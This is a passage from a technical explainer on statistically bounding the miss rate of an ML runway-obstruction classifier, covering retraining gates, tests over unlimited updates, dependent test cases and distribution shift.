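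The fixed limit of 1 in 1,000 protects the runway manufacturer from unlimited bio-creep, because it does not shift as small losses accumulate. But like Baseline, a test against this limit does not protect improvements the manufacturer has already made. If the first version misses 1 in 10,000 occupied runways, later versions can become almost ten times worse and still meet the requirement. Ruling out a decline of even 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 scenes on which the old and new versions give the same answer.

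### How often does retraining do harm?

Blind's success in the third simulation raises the question of how often real retraining makes a classifier worse. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) investigated this for software that detects attacks in network traffic. Such software often retrains when a monitor signals that the traffic has changed, but that signal doesn't show that the retrained classifier is better than the one in use.

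The experiments used three public datasets of network traffic to build streams in which the traffic gradually changed from one type to another. After each confirmed alarm, the system trained a candidate classifier. One policy always installed the candidate. Another, the *point gate*, first tested the candidate and the current classifier on a small labelled sample of 32 or 64 connections, and installed the candidate if it did at least as well. A stricter version required the candidate to do better. Classifiers were scored by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of attacks and the share of harmless connections that a classifier identifies correctly.

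In several of the original experiments, always installing the candidate was worse on average than never updating. The point gate was also unreliable, since 23% of the updates it installed were harmful. Such errors are unsurprising with only 16 attacks and 16 harmless connections, because one answer changes balanced accuracy by about three percentage points. The gate can therefore easily miss a smaller loss or register a false gain.

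But the harm came largely from how the experiments built the candidates. Before classifying a connection, the software rescales its measurements and compresses them into a few numbers. The original set-up fitted this step to the first training data and made every candidate use it, even after the traffic had changed. The candidates also had only 512 training examples per class, while the classifier in use had 2,000. When Fernández-Barrios and colleagues let each candidate fit its own preprocessing, the average harm under full change disappeared. When the traffic had not changed, candidates still did worse with 512 examples per class, but not with 2,000. In the gradually changing streams, the larger training sets raised balanced accuracy by 0.53, 1.67 and 0.38 percentage points on the three datasets.

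The loss also depended on the type of classifier. Unlike the support vector machine used in the main experiments, random forests, logistic regression and a simple neural network had no net loss even under the original set-up.

The gate's value depended on the same conditions. It helped when the candidates were at a disadvantage but brought no detectable average benefit when they were not. An audit also found identical records across the training, validation and evaluation data, a form of leakage that splitting by row number doesn't prevent. When Fernández-Barrios and colleagues repeated the central experiments without the overlap, larger training sets still helped, but some of their conclusions about which policies worked well became weaker.

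They also replayed 13 streams of real traffic in chronological order. In every stream, always installing the candidate did at least as well overall as never updating. This is the most realistic evidence in the study, and it suggests that routine retraining is often harmless. They avoid estimating how often harm would occur in practice. Even if the replays had been a random sample of deployments, 13 without net harm would only put an upper bound of 21% on the rate of net harm.

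The more serious limitation for the runway classifier is that the study uses balanced accuracy, which combines missed attacks and false alarms. The gain from larger training sets came mainly from fewer false alarms. The study's main lesson for the manufacturer is that, if updates keep failing their tests, it should check whether each new network had enough data and suitable preprocessing before concluding that retraining doesn't work.

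### Can a gate remain safe for ever?

An unlimited series of updates seems to force a choice. If every test has the same small chance of passing a bad version, the expected number of false approvals can grow without limit. If the tests become stricter, good versions may stop passing. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, claims to prove that no gate based on classification can avoid this choice.

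Write δ_t for the probability that the gate approves an unsafe update at step *t*, and τ_t for the probability that it approves a safe one. Scrivens asks for a finite sum of all the δ_t, which limits the total risk, and an infinite sum of all the τ_t, so that improvements never stop. The gate sees some evidence about each update, and this evidence has one probability distribution for safe updates and another for unsafe ones. If the two overlap, a standard inequality gives

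τ_t ≤ *C* δ_t^β, with β < 1,

where *C* depends on how different the distributions are. Suppose δ_t shrinks like 1/*t*². If the distributions satisfy a technical condition, β can be larger than one half, so δ_t^β shrinks faster than 1/*t* and its sum is finite. The gate would then approve only a finite number of improvements.

An acceptance test can avoid this by collecting more data each time. Let the test of version *t* pass an inadequate version with a probability of at most

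α_t = 6α / (π²*t*²).

These levels add up to exactly α, because the sum of 1/*t*² over all *t* is π²/6. With α = 0.05, the chance of ever approving an inadequate version is at most 5%, even if the manufacturer goes on submitting versions for ever. The failure-free test then takes

*n*_t = ln(1/α_t) / −ln(1 − *p*) ≈ (3.49 + 2 ln *t*) / *p* demands,

which grows only with the logarithm of *t*.

| Version | Level α_t | Demands without a miss | Pass rate at a true miss rate of 0.0001 | Pass rate at 0.0005 |
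|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | about 3,490 | 71% | 17% |
| 12 | 0.021% | about 8,460 | 43% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 0.0003% | about 12,700 | 28% | 0.2% |

The pass rate of a version with a miss rate of 0.0001 falls roughly like *t*^(−0.2). The sum of these pass rates is infinite, so such versions keep passing forever, though less and less often. For versions at half the limit, the pass rate falls like 1/*t*. The sum is still infinite, but it grows so slowly that only about one of the first hundred versions would pass. For versions between half the limit and the limit, the sum is finite.

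Allowing some misses on a larger sample solves this problem. At the hundredth version, a test that allows five misses in about 24,000 demands has the same level α_t but passes a version with a miss rate of 0.0001 about 96% of the time. For any miss rate below the limit, the pass rate can approach 100% if the test size grows in proportion to ln *t*.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because one of its conditions fails. Scrivens assumes that the distributions of the evidence stay the same from step to step. An extension allows them to change only if the difference between them stays below a fixed bound. As the number of test demands grows, the results of good and bad versions become easier to tell apart, so *C* grows too, and the right-hand side of the inequality need not have a finite sum.

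The same assumption explains the paper's most striking figure. Scrivens considers a million updates, allows one expected false approval in total, and assumes that the evidence for safe and unsafe updates differs by one standard deviation. A classifier could then approve at most about 87 safe updates, while a method based on proof could approve 500,000. But if the overlap comes from sampling noise, more data would reduce it, because the separation between two averages, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the sample size. About 23 times as much independent data per update would increase the separation to 4.75 standard deviations, and the classifier could also approve about 500,000.

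Scrivens's result does apply to a gate that judges every update on the same limited kind of evidence. In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested 18 such gates on a small neural network that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. Most of them had to predict whether a modified network would be safe from its weights or a few features. All 18 failed, including one that approved 37% of the unsafe modifications and 42% of the safe ones, which is hardly better than chance. Scrivens also tested three gates from research on safe reinforcement learning that could run the full safety simulation for each modification. Two of these approved some safe modifications and no unsafe ones, but Scrivens objects that they were in effect running the complete safety check. An acceptance test also runs the safety check, but on a random sample,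 so it can succeed where a prediction from the weights fails.

As an alternative, Scrivens recommends another provably safe region of weights. The gate approves any update whose weights stay within a calculated distance of those of a safe network. It makes no false approvals within the scenarios that the calculation covers, but the distance can be very small. For a language model with about 7 billion parameters, the region had room for only about two training steps. Like other formal proofs, this one is hard to apply to camera images.

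The runway manufacturer can therefore keep updating indefinitely with a bounded total risk, but it needs many more test scenes. The first 100 failure-free tests would take about 1.08 million scenes of occupied runways, compared with about 300,000 without a correction for multiple tests. If every version had a true miss rate of 0.0001, about 35 of the 100 would pass, compared with about 74 without the correction. Submitting versions quarterly instead of monthly would reduce the total over the same period to about 285,000 scenes, because there would be fewer tests and each would need a smaller correction.

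## What if the test cases are not independent?

Testing each new version requires many scenes, and the easiest way to collect them is to take several images of each obstruction. But the sample sizes given so far assume independent cases. If the classifier tends to miss either all the images of an obstruction or none of them, the test provides less evidence than the same number of independent cases would, and the bound is too low.

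### Where dependence comes from

For a deterministic classifier without memory, the results are independent if the tester draws each scene independently from the operational profile and labels it correctly, even if some scenes look alike. Dependence comes from how the tester collects and labels the scenes.

Video is the obvious source of dependent test cases, because an obstruction that is hard to detect in one frame is probably still hard to detect in the next. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) has to solve this problem before it can bound a robot's risk. *TRIM* (2026), which proposes a monitor for laser-based object detection in cars, adds that failures often develop gradually as an object becomes hidden or a sensor degrades.

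Medical test sets often contain several images of the same patient, and patients at the same hospital share scanners and staff. Many studies in the systematic review *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Dental Caries Detection* treated several teeth or images from the same person as independent, which can make results look more precise than they are. The records used in *Enhanced Esophageal Cancer Detection Using Spectrum‐Aided Vision Enhancer* did not link images to patients, so nobody could correct for this.

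A shared sensor or annotator can make otherwise unrelated test cases dependent. If the tester films every approach with the same clean camera, the tester learns nothing about how the classifier performs with a dirty one. If an annotator overlooks small vehicles and marks the runways they are on as clear, the tester won't count the classifier's failures to detect those vehicles.

Successive versions of a classifier are also related. The manufacturer trains them on overlapping data, and they tend to miss the same runways, so a run of good updates is weaker evidence about the next one than it seems. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues declined to count clustered updates as independent trials.

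### The design effect

Suppose a test consists of clusters of *m* cases, such as approaches with *m* frames each, and any two results in a cluster have correlation ρ. At ρ = 0 one result carries no information about the other, and at ρ = 1 they are always the same. Let *p* be the miss rate per frame. The variance of the number of misses in a cluster is the sum of *m* terms *p*(1 − *p*), one for each frame, and *m*(*m* − 1) terms ρ*p*(1 − *p*), one for each ordered pair of frames:

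*mp*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

If the frames were independent, the variance would be *mp*(1 − *p*), so dependence multiplies it by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, which is called the *design effect*. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent cases that would estimate the miss rate equally well. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) uses the same derivation for repeated answers from a language model.

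Suppose the runway tester films 100 approaches, takes 30 frames from each and finds no misses in the 3,000 images. If the correlation within an approach is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the images are equivalent to about 194 independent cases. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 1.5% on the miss rate, compared with 0.1% if all 3,000 images were independent.

Taking more frames per approach hardly helps. The effective size of a single cluster cannot exceed 1/ρ, as *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) points out for human ratings, so each approach counts as at most two independent cases, however many frames it has. To reach 0.1% with 30 frames per approach, the tester would need about 1,550 approaches. The same limit applies to a history of updates. If the outcomes of 20 updates had a correlation of 0.5, they would count as fewer than two independent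 outcomes.

A small correlation matters if the clusters are large. Suppose the tester films 2,995 approaches, one frame each, at ten airports, and the correlation within an airport is only 0.01. The design effect is about 4, and the bound rises to 0.4%. Each airport counts as at most 100 independent cases, however many approaches the tester films there, so ten airports cannot support a bound of 0.1%.

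Whether the tester needs this correction depends on which airports the claim covers. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites a result by Abadie and colleagues that whether to treat cases as clustered depends on how they were sampled, not on correlation alone. If the airline flies only to these ten airports and the tester samples approaches at random from all of its traffic, the approaches are independent draws from the operational profile, so no correction is needed. If the ten airports are meant to represent a hundred, the tester needs the correction.

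### How large is the correlation in practice?

The 0.5 in the runway example is an assumption, and measured values vary widely. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests language models on questions about industrial maintenance, with about 45 questions derived from each rule. Across 30 models, the correlation between questions on the same rule was 0.87 to 0.91. The design effect was about 40, so the set gave about as much information as 130 independent questions. At 75% accuracy, accounting for this correlation increases the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

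For dental X-rays, by contrast, allowing for dependence barely changed the confidence intervals. *Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Oral and Maxillofacial Radiologists* calculated its intervals by resampling whole patients, which accounts for dependence within a patient. One radiologist missed 8.4% of the 438 findings that were present, with a 95% interval of 5.9% to 11.2%. Treating the findings as independent gives 5.8% to 11.0%, and the intervals for the other four readers agree just as closely. Errors on different findings in the same patient must therefore have been nearly uncorrelated. Frames of one approach all show the same obstruction, so errors on them are presumably much more correlated.

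The manufacturer should measure this correlation on occupied runways alone. If it also included clear runways, even a perfect classifier's answers would appear perfectly correlated within each approach, because they would be "occupied" in every frame of some approaches and "clear" in every frame of others. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) avoids this mistake by calculating the design effect separately for each true class.

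### Why the formula is only a guide when there are no misses

A test without misses provides no estimate of ρ, because all its results are the same. The tester has to take ρ from another test, perhaps of an earlier version whose errors clustered differently. In the runway example, increasing ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise the bound from 1.5% to 2.7%.

Knowing ρ is not enough to determine how likely a clean test is. The table shows the exact 95% bounds after 100 clean approaches of 30 frames each, for three patterns of misses that all have a correlation of 0.5.

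| Pattern of misses | Bound on the miss rate per frame |
|---|---|
| In a random half of the approaches all frames have the same result, and in the other half they are independent | 0.2% |
| The miss rate varies between approaches according to a beta distribution | 0.75% |
| The classifier misses about half of the frames in a few hard approaches and none in the others | 1.5% |

In the first pattern, isolated misses would soon appear in the approaches with independent frames, so a test with no misses gives a much lower bound. In the third, all the misses are in a few approaches, and the sample may not include any of them. This is almost the worst possible pattern. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no pattern with this correlation gives a bound above about 1.55% if the approaches are independent of each other. The design effect therefore gives a cautious answer here, but only if the tester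 uses the right correlation.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, advises against putting the effective sample size into the exact binomial bound, which is defined only for a whole number of independent cases. She recommends a beta-binomial model, the second pattern in the table. The model halves the bound on these figures by assuming a particular shape for the variation between approaches, but a clean test cannot confirm that shape.

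### The whole approach as the unit of test

The tester can avoid estimating ρ by counting each approach as one case and scoring it as a miss if the classifier missed any frame. If 100 approaches contain no misses, at most 3% of approaches contain one, at 95% confidence. If all approaches have the same number of frames, the share of missed frames can't exceed the share of approaches with a miss, so 3% also bounds the miss rate per frame, whatever the correlation within an approach. This bound is twice the previous figure, but it requires only that the approaches be independent. A bound of 0.1% again takes 2,995 approaches.

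Using the approach as the unit also matches the requirement, which limits misses per demand, because each approach is one demand. But someone has to decide how many missed frames count as a missed approach. A single missed frame may be harmless if the detector raises the alarm on the next one. In the driving system described in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the software loses track of a stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash. If a detector misses 1% of frames independently, the probability that it misses 14 particular frames in a row is 10⁻²⁸. If it has the same miss rate but each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability is 0.0025.

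The choice of unit can also change the measured error rate. *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence classifier for histologic grading* reports that a classifier for tumours of the duodenum had a sensitivity of 86.8% on single images and 92.1% when it combined several. Kaur gives an example of mixed units, in which the developers of the language model Claude 2 sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts but reported harmful answers to 4 prompts. Nobody can calculate the rate per answer, which is what matters to users, without knowing how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

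Some vision systems have to be tested on whole sequences of images. The landing system in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) uses a neural network to find the runway in each image and conventional software to track the runway's corners from frame to frame, so the system's output depends on the whole sequence. To meet Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions, the system would have to reset between approaches, so that each approach counts as one input.

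### Other ways to handle dependence

If a tester needs the miss rate per frame, the simplest solution is to draw one random frame from each of 2,995 approaches. This requires only a record of which approach each frame came from.

When there are many clusters and some misses, the tester can keep all the frames and correct the margin of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes *clustered standard errors*, which grow as results within a cluster agree more. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) applies the idea to common measures of classifier performance and uses pilot data to plan the sample size. The method needs about 50 independent clusters. *GYROval* reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% have an actual rate of 8% to 12%. For small clustered test sets, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) favours a Bayesian model that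 includes the clusters.

*Block resampling* suits a long recording without obvious clusters. The tester cuts the recording into blocks, repeatedly draws random sets of them and measures how much the miss rate varies between sets. The blocks must be longer than the dependence lasts, so the tester has to know roughly how long that is. Neither clustered standard errors nor block resampling works for a failure-free test. Without a miss there is no variation to measure, so both methods estimate a miss rate of zero with a margin of error of zero.

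Some concentration inequalities also hold for dependent sequences, if the tester can bound how strongly each result depends on the previous ones. For a *Markov chain*, a sequence in which the next state depends only on the current one, a version of Hoeffding's inequality replaces *n* with *n*(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*), where *r* is an upper bound on the correlation between successive states. Estimating a miss rate to within 0.001 at 95% confidence takes about 1.5 million demands if the demands are independent, and 19 times as many if *r* is 0.9.

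### A model of dependent demands

Whole approaches can also depend on each other if the tester records them one after another, for example on the same foggy evening. Salako and Zhao studied this problem in two papers from 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. They used a Markov chain that Jerome Klotz described in 1973.

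The Klotz model has two parameters. One is the miss rate *x*, and the other is λ, the probability that a miss is followed by another miss. To keep the overall miss rate at *x*, the probability of a miss after a correct answer has to be (1 − λ)*x*/(1 − *x*). If λ = *x*, the demands are independent. If λ is higher, misses cluster, and so do correct answers. If it is lower, they alternate more than they would by chance. The probability of *n* demands without a miss is

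(1 − *x*)[1 − (1 − λ)*x*/(1 − *x*)]ⁿ⁻¹.

For a runway classifier exactly at the limit, with *x* = 0.001, the chance of passing the test of 2,995 demands is as follows.

| Probability that a miss follows a miss (λ) | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | 5% |
| 0.5 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 74% |
| 1 | 99.9% |

At λ = 0.5, the tester needs about twice as many demands to bring the chance back to 5%, and at λ = 0.9 about ten times as many. At λ = 1, every result is the same as the first, so a longer test adds no evidence. A classical test therefore cannot bound the miss rate without some limit on dependence.

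### Putting doubt about independence into the prior

Salako and Zhao have the assessor state the probabilities that successive results are positively dependent, negatively dependent, or independent, so the assessor doesn't need to know λ. The first paper combines these probabilities with a complete prior for the miss rate. The second requires only a partial belief about the miss rate, such as being 90% sure that it is at most 0.0001. Conservative Bayesian inference then finds the worst prior consistent with these statements.

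That prior places the positive dependence where it does most harm, on a classifier that just breaks the limit and has λ = 1. Write φ for the probability of positive dependence, θ for the confidence that the miss rate is at most ε, and *p* for the limit. If φ is no larger than 1 − θ, the guaranteed confidence in the limit after *n* clean demands is very nearly

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ + φ(1 − *p*)].

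Without the doubt about independence, this is the earlier formula for conservative Bayesian inference. The new last term does not shrink as the test gets longer. For the runway classifier, with θ = 0.9, ε = 0.0001 and *p* = 0.001, this term has the following effect.

| Clean demands | Confidence with no doubt | With 1% doubt | With 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 830 | 95.0% | 94.4% | 92.0% |
| 2,995 | 99.3% | 97.9% | 92.7% |
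| 20,000 | almost 100% | 92.4% | 70.9% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

With 1% doubt that the test cases are independent, the assessor needs about 1,010 clean demands instead of 830 to reach 95% confidence. With 5% doubt, no number of clean demands is enough. In both cases, confidence eventually falls as the clean record grows. A classifier with a miss rate of 0.0001 should miss about ten of 100,000 demands, so even a good classifier is unlikely to have a perfect record over that many. Perfect dependence between the test cases explains such a record much better. In practice, this could mean that all the test scenes were easy or that the tester's software failed to register misses.

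Salako and Zhao give an example of how sensitive the result can be. The software handles 100,000 demands without a failure, and the assessor's prior belief concerns a failure probability of 10⁻⁵. Under independence, the 99% bound is 0.000047. A doubt of only 0.35% about independence raises the bound to 0.1, about 2,000 times as high.

A few failures can help, because they rule out perfect dependence. Confidence can then approach certainty if many successes follow, although this takes much more testing, especially if the failures were consecutive. However, if the failures were isolated and the assessor's confidence in positive dependence was at least θ, the guaranteed confidence stays at zero however long the test continues.

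Assuming independence is sometimes harmless. Doubt about negative dependence has almost no effect on a failure-free test, since alternating results would soon have produced a failure. Doubt about positive dependence matters little in a short test, and it takes longer to matter if the assessor started out very confident in the system. In the first paper, three assessors with different priors each assign a 5% probability to positive dependence and 5% to negative dependence. As the test gets longer, their confidence at first almost matches the result under independence, then peaks and falls.

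Confidence also doesn't collapse if the software might be perfect. If an assessor is 70% sure that a simple reactor protection system has no faults, and sees a 1% chance that the tests are positively dependent, confidence rises towards 98.6%. This exception doesn't apply to neural networks. Assuming independence is therefore most optimistic when a complex system has a long record without failures, which is the evidence a manufacturer would most like to use.

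### What the assessor must assume instead

Salako and Zhao show that an assessor need not be certain that test cases are independent, but their method replaces that assumption with several others. The assessor must quantify the doubt about independence, and in the examples the difference between 1% and 5% doubt can decide the result. The assessor must also assume that each outcome depends directly only on the one before it, and that the miss rate and the kind of dependence stay constant.

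The runway tester can provide evidence that φ is small by drawing approaches at random from different days, airports and aircraft, resetting the system between them, and planting known misses to check that the scoring software detects them. Unlike a longer test, these precautions directly address the pessimistic explanations.

The Klotz model assumes a constant miss rate, which is harder to defend once the classifier is in service. Salako and Zhao point out that the model cannot represent an update that adds or removes faults, or a season in which bad weather makes failures more likely.

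## What happens to the bound when operating conditions change?

Airports, vehicles, seasons and rules all change, so the runway classifier's bound can fail even if the manufacturer never touches the weights. Researchers call a difference between test conditions and service conditions *distribution shift*, and classify it by what changes:

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Runway example | Medical example |
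|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs | The right answer for a given input | The airline adds an airport with more unlit vehicles | A hospital starts to treat older patients |
| Label shift | The proportions of the classes | The inputs within each class | More runways are occupied | A disease becomes more common |
| Concept drift | The right answer for a given input | The inputs | The authority rules that a hovering drone is an obstruction | Doctors redefine a disease |

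Covariate shift can invalidate the bound even if no single image becomes harder to classify. The variant of the invented update that missed 4 of 100 unlit vehicles had a miss rate of 0.0005 when these vehicles made up 1% of obstructions. If they made up 10%, the same weights would have a miss rate of 0.0041, four times the limit.

Label shift alone leaves the miss rate unchanged. But if the share of approaches with an occupied runway rises from 1% to 5%, a classifier that misses 1 in 1,000 occupied runways will miss 50 per million approaches instead of 10. The safety engineer then has to redo the collision calculation.

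Concept drift is hard to notice because the images look the same as before, although some of the old labels are now wrong.

Real shifts often combine these kinds, and they may show up in one performance measure but not another. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* followed a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. The model was trained on data from 2016 and 2017 and tested on data from the next six years. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random admitted patient above a random patient who went home, rose slightly from 0.860 to 0.875. But the average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Retraining every six months raised the AUROC to 0.893, and retraining every quarter did no better.

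### How far the error rate can rise

The *total variation distance* between the old profile P and the new profile P′ is the largest change in the probability of any set of scenes:

TV(P, P′) = max over all sets *A* of |P(*A*) − P′(*A*)|.

The scenes that the classifier misses are one such set, so their probability can't rise by more than this distance:

R(*w*, P′) ≤ R(*w*, P) + TV(P, P′).

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) gives the same inequality for any error measure with values between 0 and 1. The inequality covers concept drift only if the two distributions are over scenes paired with their correct labels.

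This bound holds for every classifier and every shift, but it is too coarse for safety claims. A distance of 0.01 means that no set of scenes has become more common by more than one percentage point, but it raises the bound on the miss rate from 0.001 to 0.011. Even if the manufacturer knew that the old miss rate was 0.0005, the bound would guarantee that the classifier stays within its limit of 0.001 only for distances up to 0.0005.

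The loss can also be real. Suppose airports introduce small inspection robots, which soon make up 2% of the obstructions on runways, and the classifier misses half of them. If it still misses 1 in 1,000 of the others, its miss rate is

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.5 ≈ 0.011,

or eleven times the limit. The total variation distance is 0.02, so the general bound is 0.021, and the classifier would almost reach it by missing every robot. A smaller bound needs some knowledge of how the classifier handles the new scenes.

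Establishing the distance requires a lot of data. Just showing that fewer than 1 in 2,000 occupied runways hold something new would take twice as many recent scenes as a fresh failure-free test.

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, derived a bound from the *Hellinger distance*, which compares the square roots of two probability densities and also lies between 0 and 1. If *h* is this distance and R the old error rate, the new error rate is at most

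R + 2(1 − *h*²)√[*h*²(2 − *h*²)R(1 − R)] + *h*²(2 − *h*²)(1 − 2R),

provided that *h*² ≤ 1 − √R. The formula treats the network as a black box, so it works for large image classifiers, where methods that depend on a network's smoothness are impractical. For the inspection robots, *h* is about 0.1 and the bound is 3.0%, which is even higher than the total variation bound.

Weber and colleagues also showed that a classifier can fail badly after a shift. They coloured the handwritten digits 0 to 4 green and 5 to 9 red, and the network learned to separate the two groups perfectly. It failed when they swapped the colours, because it had relied on colour more than shape. Their certificate covers such shifts if someone supplies the distance, but they concede that estimating it from data remains largely an open problem.

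### Certificates for limited shifts

If only the inputs change, the tester can reuse old results by giving more weight to scenes that have become more common. Write *v*(*x*) for the probability of scene *x* under the new profile divided by its probability under the old one. Then

R(*w*, P′) = average over P of *v*(X) × [1 if the classifier misses X, otherwise 0].

If no scene has become more than *B* times as common, the miss rate can't have risen more than *B*-fold. For example, if the share of unlit vehicles rises from 1% to 10%, *B* is 10 and a bound of 0.001 becomes 0.01. Adding the total variation distance of 0.09 to the original bound would instead give 0.091. For rare errors, a limit on the ratio is therefore much more useful than a limit on the distance.

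To keep the bound within 0.001 after such a shift, the manufacturer would need about 30,000 clean scenes from the old profile, or 2,995 from the new one. The method fails completely for the inspection robots because the test included no scenes with them to reweight.

In practice, the tester has to estimate the weights, which can remove most of their benefit. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that may decline to answer a question. Its procedure certifies that a program answers at least a set share of questions and gets at most a set share of its answers wrong, and it refuses to certify if the evidence is insufficient. In 1,024 simulated settings, the procedure issued 583 certificates when given the exact weights but only 8 when it estimated them. None of these certificates was wrong. A simpler method without this guarantee violated its promised limits significantly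 often in 662 of the settings.

Liu and colleagues also prove that if the tester knows only a maximum for the weights, no method can do as well as is possible with known weights, however large the samples are. Their procedure did not certify the program when tested on a real shift from questions about one collection of texts to questions about news articles. Withholding certification is right for a safety test, but it leaves the manufacturer without a bound.

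*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) bounds a classifier's error under new conditions without using labels from them. The method looks for a second classifier that agrees with the deployed one on old data but disagrees with it as much as possible on new data. The deployed classifier's error can rise by at most that disagreement, assuming the correct answers don't differ from its outputs more than the second classifier's answers do. Nobody can check this assumption without labels, which explains the "almost" in the title.

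For label shift, Senz, Bunse and Morik (2022), in *Certifiable Active Class Selection in Multi-Class Classification*, provide a certificate for developers who choose the class proportions of their data, as a team that stages obstructions does. With two classes, the change in the overall error rate is exactly

(change in one class's share) × (difference between the two error rates).

With more than two classes, the change in overall error is at most the largest shift in any class's share times the sum of all the classes' error rates. In experiments on six datasets, where the overall error was allowed to change by up to 10 percentage points, the certified range for each class's share varied from about 5 points either way for one classifier to any proportion for another.

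Only one of the 216,000 certificates failed, although the 5% failure probability allowed 10,800 failures. Senz and colleagues attribute this to the looseness of their inequality. The certificate assumes that the inputs within each class stay the same. A tolerance of 10 percentage points is also a hundred times the runway limit. The runway tester could apply the same idea to kinds of obstruction rather than to "occupied" and "clear", but would then need a tight bound for each kind. If only 30 of the 2,995 scenes contain an unlit vehicle, a test with no misses bounds the miss rate on unlit vehicles at 9.5%.

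### Distance as a warning sign

*SafeML* uses statistical distances as a warning sign rather than as part of a proof. It stores the distribution of each input measurement from training and compares it with the distribution in a batch of unlabelled inputs from service. If the two are close, the system keeps using the classifier's output. Otherwise, it requests more data or hands over to a person. One of the distances it uses is the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance*, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves.

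The method also estimates accuracy from the distance, and this estimate can be badly wrong. In one artificial dataset, the classes depend on a combination of two measurements, and a straight line can't separate them. A linear classifier's accuracy in its worst trial was only 50.8%, hardly better than guessing, but the estimate was 98.6% with one of the distances and 77.2% with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. For the four other classifiers on the same data, most of the estimates were within about seven percentage points of the accuracy in the worst trial.

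Accuracy can fall substantially even when the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is small. This distance is never larger than the total variation distance, and it can be close to zero when the total variation distance, and with it the possible rise in the error rate, is large. It also can't detect concept drift, because it uses only the inputs. A change that produces a large distance may be harmless if it affects only a part of the image that the classifier ignores.

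SafeML sets no threshold for an unacceptable distance. *Keep your Distance* (2022) proposes ways to choose the threshold and the number of samples, but *Q-SafeML* (2025) still describes threshold tuning as a challenge. Sample size is a serious obstacle for the runway classifier. Even if some measurement separated the inspection robots perfectly from everything else, the distance would be only 0.02. A distance that small would be significant at the 5% level only after about 4,600 occupied runways, or almost four years of the airline's traffic.

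SafeML has nevertheless attracted interest from industry. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) lists applications in self-driving cars, robotics and wind turbine blade inspection, and notes that DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, cites the method. SafeML is a reasonable way to decide when to look more closely, but it can't replace an error bound.

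### Changes that the classifier causes

Some shifts happen because people act on the classifier's outputs. If a hospital model warns that a patient is likely to die, doctors may treat that patient more intensively and prevent the death. The records then show a patient who had the warning signs but survived, and a model retrained on those records underestimates how dangerous the signs are.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, using data from 130,000 critical care admissions at two health systems. According to HealthDay (2023), a model that predicts deaths lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after retraining. No approach to updating maintained performance in every scenario. The simulation also included models introduced one after another or at the same time, because one model's warnings can change the data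 another depends on. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises the conclusion that models can impair themselves and each other.

These figures come from a simulation, so they depend on how effectively the simulated doctors respond to warnings. But the effect requires only a useful model and doctors who act on it, so a more successful model can corrupt its own training data more. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems track the people affected by predictions. Developers could then exclude or adjust those people's records before retraining.

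The classifier can also determine which cases get a label, a problem known as *selective labels*. When the runway classifier raises an alarm, the crew goes around and someone inspects the runway, but when it shows "clear", nobody inspects it unless the crew notices something. Suppose the classifier misses 20 of 10,000 occupied runways, twice the limit, and crews report 8 of those misses. The miss rate calculated from the airline's records is then about 0.0008, which is within the limit. If the manufacturer labels the other 12 scenes "clear" and retrains on them, the next version will learn to repeat the misses.

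Inspecting a random sample of runways after "clear" outputs would remove this bias, but it would take many inspections. If one runway in 100 is occupied and the classifier misses 1 in 1,000 of those, inspectors would find about one miss per 100,000 inspections. Staged scenes also avoid the bias because their labels don't depend on the classifier's output.

Adversaries cause an extreme shift in the inputs, because they look for ones that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose a baggage scanner misses 1 in 1,000 prohibited items in a random test. A smuggler who knows how to pack an item so that the scanner misses it succeeds every time. If 1% of prohibited items come from such smugglers, the overall miss rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

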